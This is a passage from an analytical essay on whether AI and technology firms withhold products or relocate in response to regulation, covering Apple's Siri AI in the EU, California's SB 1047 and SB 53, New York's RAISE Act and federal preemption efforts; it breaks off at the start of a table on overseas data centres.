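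Apple can withhold Siri AI at little cost, which strengthens its position whether or not it set out to bargain. Europeans still buy iPhones without the assistant, and few are likely to switch over one missing feature, especially as Android's own assistant is in dispute with the same regulator. In the earlier inequality for withholding a product, the lost profit *L* is small and the possible fine is very large, so withholding would make sense for Apple even if it had no hope of changing the law. This is the main reason for doubting that bargaining explains the decision.

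mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* suggests instead that Apple had not finished the product and found the EU a convenient culprit. Siri AI was indeed still in beta in December 2026 and did not support German. But it supported English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and Apple had offered it on European Macs since September, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The talks have not produced a result. After Apple's June briefing, Gruber saw no middle ground between the two sides. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen on 30 June. The EU called the exchange "constructive", but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, found no sign of an agreement. The US government also gives Apple leverage, since President Trump has attacked European technology rules and fines as harmful to American companies. The Commission insists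 that it keeps the DMA out of trade negotiations.

Apple's tone softened in the autumn. At the HomeView announcement it said it was working constructively with the EU to find a solution. mobiFlip passed on a journalist's report, based on conversations around an Apple event, that prospects were better than Apple's official notices suggested and that an agreement over alternative app stores had helped. If so, this supports the bargaining explanation, because the terms for app stores don't affect whether rival assistants are safe. However, the report is second-hand, and mobiFlip's date of spring 2027 for a European launch is a guess.

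With the test versions of iOS 27.3, Apple let all developers connect their apps to Siri AI. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* points out that this does not resolve the dispute, which is about other assistants' access to the iPhone, not other apps' access to Siri. At the start of December, Siri AI was still missing from EU iPhones, iPads and Watches, and Apple had set no date, according to Fakti.bg's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses*. EU iPhone users had by then waited almost three months since the September release, less than they had waited for Apple Intelligence. Infobae reports that the journalist Mark Gurman considers a similar delay of about five months the best case.

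Google's draft terms for rival assistants on Android are due on 1 February 2027. If those assistants then run on European Android phones without much harm, Apple will find it harder to defend its security argument. If scammers exploit the new access, as Google predicts, the Commission will have a stronger reason to accept an intermediary like the one Apple proposed.

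## The argument that SB 1047 would drive AI firms out of California

Meta and Apple responded to European rules by holding products back. Opponents of SB 1047, California's bill on the safety of frontier models, predicted that AI companies and their engineers would go further and leave the state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

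### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. The compute threshold was ten times the one at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set the compute thresholds, but the cost thresholds would change only with inflation.

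The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's Attorney General.

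Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model. The bill therefore clearly covered internal use, while it is unclear whether the AI Act does.

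The bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model.

The Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for later violations. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. The bill also protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

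### What changed in August 2024

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August to answer some of the criticism. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reports that he removed criminal liability, dropped a proposed regulator and added protection for smaller open-source developers. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, sent him a letter on 2 August that shows the earlier text.

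| Subject | Text criticised on 2 August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on a model's risks | An officer signs under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs, with no mention of perjury |
| Who can change the compute thresholds | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with approval from a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuned models | Compute threshold only | Compute threshold and a cost above $10 million |
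| Court orders | Could expressly include shutting down or deleting a model | Described only in general terms |

Opposition continued after the amendments. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, but Fei-Fei Li, another AI researcher, did not. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a reference article on the bill, gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

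### Who threatened to leave and who predicted it

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI is often remembered as having threatened to leave California, but Kwon described it as a San Francisco company and did not say that it would move. He spent most of the letter arguing that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models.

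Kwon also endorsed a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. A company could do either without moving its laboratory. Meta, Google's parent company and Anthropic were all already incorporated in Delaware, and a company that withholds a model from Californians can keep its offices in San Francisco. Lofgren's example was a withheld launch, Meta's decision not to release its multimodal models in Europe.

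Among the leading laboratories, OpenAI came closest to taking action. Bloomberg reported, citing one anonymous source, that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation in California. The report appeared while OpenAI was campaigning against the bill. Even if it is accurate, postponing an expansion is a much smaller step than leaving the state.

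Google and Meta complained about the bill's effect on California but did not threaten to leave. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that the state would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. In Meta's letter, deputy chief privacy officer Rob Sherman argued that the bill would deter innovation and discourage companies from publishing their models. He also objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

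The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders wrote that SB 1047's vague language could "kill California tech" and claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed the claim about jail because the perjury clause behind it applied to people who lied to the state. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill could become another decision "that pushes tech companies out of California". The trade group Chamber of Progress made the same forecast in the title of its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

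Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco and trains frontier models, was the kind of company that opponents expected SB 1047 to drive away. It first offered to support the bill if Wiener made several amendments, including dropping the Frontier Model Division. After he made some of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

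### The Encina study

The most sweeping forecast came from the consultancy Encina Advisors, whose six-page slide presentation *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (12 August 2024) concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would shut down or move out of state.

Encina does not name a client for the study. The California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a research group affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce, lists it among its reports. The chamber, which led the coalition against the bill, publicised the findings in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) without mentioning who paid for the study. The foundation may well have commissioned it, but the listing does not prove that.

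Encina gave figures for the size of California's AI industry, argued that the bill would create legal uncertainty, and concluded that companies would leave. It did not estimate how many would leave, survey companies, compare the cost of complying with the cost of moving, or look at what had happened after earlier laws.

Both of its arguments about start-ups came from an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz. The first was that nobody could tell which expenses counted towards the $100 million threshold. The bill's final text largely settles this by counting only the cost of compute, at average cloud prices, and not salaries or data purchases. The second was that rising computing power would bring more start-ups under the bill.

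Encina reported 111,259 workers who paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax, but these figures cover a whole category of research in the physical, engineering and life sciences. Because the category includes laboratories that have nothing to do with AI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, the figures do not measure what California stood to lose. Encina also described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32 per cent increase. The correct figure is about 132 per cent, and the chamber repeated the mistake.

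The study does document how much of the industry was in California. The state had 32 of the 50 companies on a Forbes list of the most promising private AI companies, and Bay Area start-ups received more than half of the world's investment in AI start-ups in 2023. These figures show that California had a lot to lose if AI firms left, but they aren't evidence that firms were likely to leave.

The prediction that firms would leave depends on three premises: the bill would raise their costs, leaving California would free them from its requirements, and other places were close substitutes for the state.

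### Whether the bill would have raised costs

A covered developer would have had to pay for tests, records, security and audits. Wiener answered that the largest laboratories had already promised, to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, to test their models for dangerous abilities. If they kept those promises, the bill would mainly have added the audit, the paperwork and the legal exposure. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models costing over $100 million to train.

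The penalties were also modest for companies of this size. For a $100 million training run, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million, about a year's pay for 46 people at the average wage in Encina's study.

Damages had no such limit, and a court order could have taken a model off the market. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto, complaining of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". This overstates the liability in the final text, which required reasonable care and let courts compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors. But a developer could not easily predict what a court would find reasonable, since safety testing was still immature. Encina cites research in which a single automated method got past the safeguards of several leading chatbots.

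The risk was greatest for companies that published their models' weights, because they could not control how others used them. Wiener pointed out that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. But the developer could still have faced a claim over harm done with a published copy, so Meta had more reason to worry than OpenAI.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that start-ups would bear these costs too, because even young AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on compute for one model. In the same letter, the firm identified only three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶. It also estimated that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, compute would rise from the lower figure to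 the threshold in about ten months, so the bill would soon have covered more models, although the $100 million floor would still have excluded most start-ups.

Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, expected its legal costs to help large technology companies at the expense of start-ups. The House Science Committee Democrats, who also opposed it, warned in a second letter that it could cement the dominance of large AI companies. If they were right, the companies that trained frontier models would have gained an advantage over their rivals and had less reason to leave California, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast of departures.

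### Whether leaving would have ended the duty

Wiener's main reply was that a company could not escape the bill by moving. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the duties depended on "doing business in California", not on a developer's location. A company that developed its model elsewhere would avoid them only by doing no business in the state, which he called the world's fifth largest economy.

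Andreessen Horowitz had already challenged this claim in its letter of 2 August. It pointed out that the bill did not require a developer to do business in California, sell to Californians or have any other link with the state. American courts presume that a state's law applies only within its borders unless the law clearly reaches further. The firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving the state.

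Its description of the bill's text was correct and remained so after the amendments. The final bill defines a developer as a person who carries out the initial training of a covered model, and nothing in it requires that person to have a connection to California. The state's 2018 privacy law, by contrast, expressly applies to companies that do business in California. Wiener did not add similar wording in the August amendments.

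Moving to Texas would not necessarily have freed a company from the bill if it kept selling in California. Many of the duties applied before a developer made a model available to the public. Offering a model to people in California is conduct in California, so a court could have enforced those duties against a Texan company without extending the law beyond the state. The duties that applied before training would have been harder to enforce, because the company would have trained the model elsewhere.

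A relocated company might therefore have escaped the requirement to write a safety protocol before training, but would probably still have had to test the model before selling it to Californians. In the earlier inequality for moving a training run, *q*, the chance that a move ends the duty, was above zero for the protocol and close to zero for the testing. A laboratory that used its models only internally had more to gain from moving, because the bill covered it in California even if it sold nothing, and a move might have freed it completely.

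A company might not have avoided the bill's requirements by moving only its computers out of California. If engineers in San Francisco started a training run in Texas, a court would have had to decide where the training took place, and the bill gave no guidance. To be safer, a company would have had to move the engineers too.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden commerce between states. This argument is weaker if the bill did not reach companies outside California, as the firm claimed elsewhere in the letter. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but an opponent of the bill could not count on winning both arguments. The Supreme Court decision on California's pork law, which the firm cites for the principle, went in the state's favour. But that law regulated sales within California, so the decision only partly supports a bill that also regulated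 training.

Leaving California could still have reduced a company's legal risk, though it would not have ended the company's duties. Courts in a company's home state can hear almost any claim against it, while courts elsewhere can generally hear only claims connected to what the company did in their state. In 2017, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that California courts could not hear claims against the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb from people who had neither bought nor taken its drug in the state. An AI developer based in Texas might have used similar reasoning to resist a case in California over harm in Ohio.

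The bill closed off one way of reducing that risk by directing courts to hold related companies jointly responsible if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably. A San Francisco company could not have counted on avoiding liability by training its models through a shell subsidiary in Nevada. Firms might have escaped the whistleblower rules more easily by moving, because courts are reluctant to apply California's employment law to people who live and work elsewhere.

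Foreign developers with no property in the United States could have ignored a Californian judgment more easily than American companies could. This was a reason to worry about competition, but American companies had little reason to move, since they would still have had customers and property in the state. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six leading open models at the time were already Chinese, according to a ranking method that Stoica had helped devise.

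### Whether other places were close substitutes

Encina suggested that companies might move to another state, because other American cities already had clusters of AI firms and moving there would cost less than going abroad. One of its sources gives this some support. In 2023 California had about 15 per cent of American AI job postings and Texas nearly 8 per cent, so California's lead in ordinary AI jobs was large but not overwhelming.

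Investment and leading companies were much more concentrated. Pollman observes that the Bay Area's advantages already keep technology companies there despite the expense. A new legal cost would have had to outweigh those advantages to drive companies out. Those advantages matter most to frontier laboratories, which depend on a small number of specialists.

Andreessen Horowitz had examples of companies choosing other states. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla moved their headquarters to Texas, and Apple announced a large campus in North Carolina. But Apple kept its headquarters in California, and all three companies made these decisions in 2020 and 2021, before any state had proposed a law like SB 1047. The decisions show that technology companies can move, but they are little evidence of whether an AI laboratory would do so to avoid safety tests.

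The firm also cited Apple's and Meta's decisions to withhold AI products from the EU as evidence that companies might leave California or exclude it from their plans. Those decisions are comparable to withholding products from California, but not to moving out of the state. Neither company was headquartered in the EU, and neither had to relocate its engineers. A San Francisco laboratory that stopped serving Californians would also have lost many of its earliest customers.

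### Whether firms would have left

An established laboratory had a weak case for leaving, because moving would have disrupted its research and risked losing staff in order to escape, at best, some of the duties. Wiener also cited California's 2018 privacy law. He said at Y Combinator that technology companies had told legislators everyone would leave if it passed, and "that did not happen". This is useful evidence about how reliable such warnings are, but weaker evidence about SB 1047, because the privacy law expressly applied to companies wherever they moved.

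The forecast is more plausible for companies that did not exist yet. A founder with three colleagues can start in Austin as easily as in San Francisco, so the cost of moving, *M*, is close to zero, and even a small legal risk can decide the location. The bill would not have applied until the company trained a model costing more than $100 million, but a founder or investor who hoped it would get that far might have preferred a state where the duties before training were less likely to apply.

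Some founders had little reason to stay in California, but those who wanted to train frontier models needed a great deal of money and people who knew how to do it, and both were concentrated in the Bay Area. The founders who could most easily start elsewhere were often building products on other companies' models, and SB 1047 would have imposed almost no duties on them.

Kwon also predicted that engineers would leave California even if their employers stayed. The bill regulated companies and gave most engineers no new duties. It also gave them new protection if they reported dangers. Engineers would have had a reason to leave only if the bill had reduced the number of interesting jobs, for example by discouraging start-ups or the publication of open models. Kwon did not estimate in his letter how many such jobs might have been lost.

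This kind of loss would have been hard to detect. A count of companies leaving California would not include a company founded in Texas, and an engineer who takes a job in Seattle may have several reasons. So opponents could have been partly right even if no well-known company moved. For the same reason, they could not have known in advance that "substantial portions" of the industry would leave.

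### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom did not cite the risk of firms leaving California among his reasons for the veto on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

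Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He thereby rejected OpenAI's main argument, that such rules should come from the federal government.

Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This is apparently the Forbes figure that Encina had used, and the Forbes list covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta. He also warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". In May he had told an AI symposium that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much. Concern about the industry's future probably influenced him, and that may have included worry about companies leaving, but he did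 not predict that any would.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of powerful companies. The veto also meant that nobody would find out whether SB 1047 would have driven companies away. The closest available test is SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed a year later.

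## What AI firms did after the rules they warned about were passed

The veto left the predictions about SB 1047 untested, but firms and trade groups gave similar warnings about laws that did pass. The EU adopted the AI Act a year after the head of OpenAI said the company might leave. California and New York enacted laws on frontier models in 2025.

### OpenAI's warning about the AI Act

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after a panel discussion in London that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. His full remark, quoted in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023), was milder than the headline: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". He objected mainly that the draft might class models such as GPT-4 as "high risk" and so subject them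 to extra safety requirements. He also told Reuters he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back".

Two days later he wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, had meanwhile answered that the rules "cannot be bargained". OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so leaving would only have meant withdrawing its products.

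The condition Altman set was not met in the form he feared, because the final Act put general-purpose models in a separate category with their own duties. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, OpenAI had successfully argued against classing its general-purpose systems as high risk. Altman's threat is unlikely to have achieved this, since by OpenAI's own account it first commented on the draft in September 2022, eight months before he spoke in London. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, found that the company had lobbied to weaken the law while publicly calling for stronger safeguards.

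OpenAI then expanded in Europe. It opened its first EU office in Dublin later in 2023, and The Next Web (2024) reported plans for offices in Paris and Brussels in October 2024. OpenAI chose Munich for its first German office. On 27 July 2026, it announced that it had leased a new EU headquarters in Dublin and would hire 250 people over two years, according to a statement from the landlord, IPUT's *OpenAI announces new EU HQ and 250 additional jobs in Ireland* (2026). Six days later, the Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act against model providers. In October, after the Commission's first requests for information, OpenAI promised another 200 jobs. It then had just over 120 employees in Ireland.

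A lease is better evidence of a company's intentions than a speech, because it commits money for years. But TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, Applied AI Lab, in Dublin* (2026) describes jobs in sales, user support, privacy and helping customers build applications. These employees serve the European market, so hiring them is weak evidence of where OpenAI trains its models. Ireland's state investment agency also supported the expansion, so it doesn't reflect only OpenAI's view of EU rules. Anthropic was looking for about 25,000 square feet of office space in Dublin in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025).

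### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026. Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces the risk of a model causing a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles dangers from its own internal use of models. The developer must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Developers set the standards in their frameworks, and the state can penalise them for breaking those standards.

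| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from certain causes | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
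| Before training | Safety protocol, security and a way to shut the model down | No separate duty |
| Before release | Test the model, and do not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model, with a summary of risk assessments |
| Internal use | Same tests and same ban as for release | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Outside audits | Every year | None, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
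| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors | Employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents |
| Operators of computing clusters | Check the identity of large customers | No duty |

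Both bills also provided for the public computing cluster CalCompute, though under SB 53 the work starts only if the legislature funds it.

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's. A first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a developer $10 million on the cheapest training run the bill covered, ten times the maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that can face it, one with $500 million in revenue. SB 53 also added little work for developers who already had safety frameworks. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers had published such documents voluntarily, and Datamation's *Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California’s First AI Safety Regulations* reports that Anthropic told lawmakers much the same about its own practice.

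Leaving California would have removed little of even this small burden. As with SB 1047, a laboratory that moved away but kept selling to Californians would very probably still have had duties, here publishing its report on each new model. It might have escaped the summaries on internal use. In the earlier inequality for moving, the burden *B* is small, and *q*, the chance that moving ends the duty, is close to zero for most of the law.

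The companies took positions that fit this calculation. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53 and that Meta called it "a positive step". OpenAI warned Newsom about duplicate state, federal and international requirements. Andreessen Horowitz, which had predicted that SB 1047 would push companies out, now objected mainly to the precedent. Its head of government affairs told Reuters, in a comment reprinted by Industry Insider — California, that the biggest danger was "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes". StateScoop reported that some critics repeated the old forecast that the law could push AI development out of the state.

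### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington policy institute CSIS, traces how the bill changed. An early version covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, as SB 1047 did, and some cheaper models that learn from the output of larger ones. It also required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers. The final law has none of these provisions. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and, like SB 53, requires developers to publish a safety framework. It is stricter than SB 53 on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours.

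No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in New York, so the law can show only whether developers will keep selling in the state once it applies, not whether one would move its headquarters over such rules.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

A company gains little by moving to avoid a state law that applies to anyone selling in the state, but a federal override would free it from the law. The industry has put much of its effort into seeking an override, with help from the Trump administration.

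Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and cut off some broadband grants to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

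Only Congress could clearly override state laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft. Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The main duties in SB 53 and RAISE concern transparency and incident reporting. In November, however, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

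Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Republicans still hold the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the scope and timing of any federal AI law are uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster than Congress. At the start of December 2026, SB 53 was in force and RAISE was four weeks from taking effect. A clause in SB 53 provides that it would give way to a federal law that overrode it.

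The warnings about SB 53 are harder to test because the federal government may override the law. A company that expects an override within a year or two has a reason to wait rather than move, even if it finds the law costly.

### California since January 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park, as they were when Wiener introduced SB 1047. None of them is known to have announced a departure over SB 53. The law covers so few companies that one move would have stood out. In May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the threshold, from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, based on public estimates of training compute. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep their compute figures secret.

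Investors have also kept funding California's AI labs. In February 2026, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic raised $30 billion and OpenAI announced a round of $110 billion. Rounds this large make California's share of AI investment a poor measure of where the activity takes place, because statistics usually assign the money to a company's headquarters, while a lab in San Francisco may spend most of it on chips in Texas.

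The figures politicians quote most often predate SB 53, so they cannot measure its effect. The California Governor's Office (2025) said in March 2025 that the state had 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Newsom had used the same number in his veto message six months earlier, and news reports used it again when he signed SB 53, so it is probably one count repeated. Datamation also reports that California had more than 15 per cent of American AI job postings and the Bay Area received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in the year before the signing. Both are close to the 2023 figures that opponents of SB 1047 had cited. The threat of that bill apparently did not reduce California's share in 2024, but a useful test of SB 53 would need figures for 2026 and later.

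Office openings are easy to misread as attempts to escape regulation, because growing companies also open offices to be near customers and recruits. Ten days after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI announced plans for offices in several cities, including New York City, Seattle, Paris and Brussels. If he had signed the bill, many people would have taken the announcement as proof that the company was fleeing California.

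There is least evidence about new companies, which a count of departures does not include. Eleven months is also too short for a founder who chose another state in 2026 to have built a frontier laboratory there.

### Moves over taxes, politics and corporate law

Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company, announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas. The legislature was debating SB 1047 at the time, but Musk said the last straw was a new state law on what schools tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. The following month he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, which opponents had warned would drive AI companies out of the state.

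In February 2026, a month after California's SB 53 took effect, SpaceX's purchase of xAI gave a frontier developer founded in the Bay Area a parent company in Texas. SpaceX had chosen Texas more than a year before the law existed, though a simple count would still record the deal as California losing a frontier developer.

Wealthy founders had another reason to leave California at about the same time. A proposed ballot measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, reportedly moved some of their personal companies out of the state shortly before that date, but Google itself stayed. Because the dates coincide, it would be easy to mistake these moves for a response to SB 53.

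A change of incorporation moves only a company's legal home. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package. Andreessen Horowitz moved its main business entity from Delaware to Nevada in 2025, complaining about Delaware's courts, but kept its offices in California. Neither change affected which AI safety rules applied.

### Meta's removal of news in Canada

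Technology companies sometimes carry out their threats. In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which requires the largest platforms to pay publishers whose news they make available. Meta had warned that it would remove news instead, and from 1 August it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada. The block was still in place two years later.

The law applied only to platforms that carried news, so blocking news ended Meta's duty under it. Meta also lost little by doing so, since it estimated that news made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Google, whose search engine is much less useful without news, also threatened to block news but agreed in November 2023 to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

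Meta withdrew a service from Canada but did not move any operations, and it kept its users, advertisers and staff there. The case makes threats to withhold a minor product more credible, including Apple's warning about the DMA, but it is not a precedent for moving a laboratory.

Meta used the same threat more successfully in Australia, where it blocked news for about a week in February 2021 and restored it after the government agreed to amend a similar law.

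### How warnings can weaken a law without anyone leaving

The companies that stayed in California stayed under a much weaker law than the one opponents had warned about. The difference was not only the result of the veto, because legislators went on cutting SB 53 in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns" after the bill had passed the committee unanimously:

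- The legislature dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- It cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- It raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- It made risk assessments of internal use confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules.

This is good evidence that opposition changed the law, but weaker evidence that threats to leave did, because opponents also complained about cost, duplication and trade secrets, and the committee did not say which complaint led to which change. The working group that Newsom appointed after the veto had also recommended a focus on transparency.

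CSIS finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed, and that the laws that passed resemble what companies already do. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

Pressure that did not depend on a company leaving has also weakened or blocked AI rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. In Utah, a Republican's bill with the same thresholds as SB 53 died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

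This makes the original warnings very hard to check, because companies stay both when lawmakers ignore a bluff and when they weaken a law in response to a sincere threat. SB 53 is a weak test of what would have happened under SB 1047, since a company that would have left California over annual audits and open-ended damages could still accept having to publish a framework it had already written. SB 53 does provide evidence against the narrower forecast that it would push AI development out of the state, at least in its first year.

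A stricter law would test the warnings better. Illinois approved a frontier AI bill in 2026 that makes outside evaluations compulsory, the provision that California and New York both dropped. But no leading frontier developer is based in Illinois, so companies that object can only stop selling there. Industry forecasts have shifted toward this kind of withdrawal. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for computer and internet companies, warned in December that inconsistent rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

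## Why US firms build computing capacity abroad

The companies that stayed in California also rent or build large data centres in other countries. Regulatory arbitrage by AI firms should be most likely in the choice of data centre sites, because a firm can escape a rule about a building by choosing another site. But most of the large overseas projects began before any American state had halted data centre construction.

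### The main projects at the end of 2026

Companies measure a data centre's size by the power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Project | Owner | Customer | Planned power | Status in late 2026 | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | OpenAI, with Oracle | 1 GW, on a campus of up to 5 GW | First 200 MW almost finished | Mostly inference |
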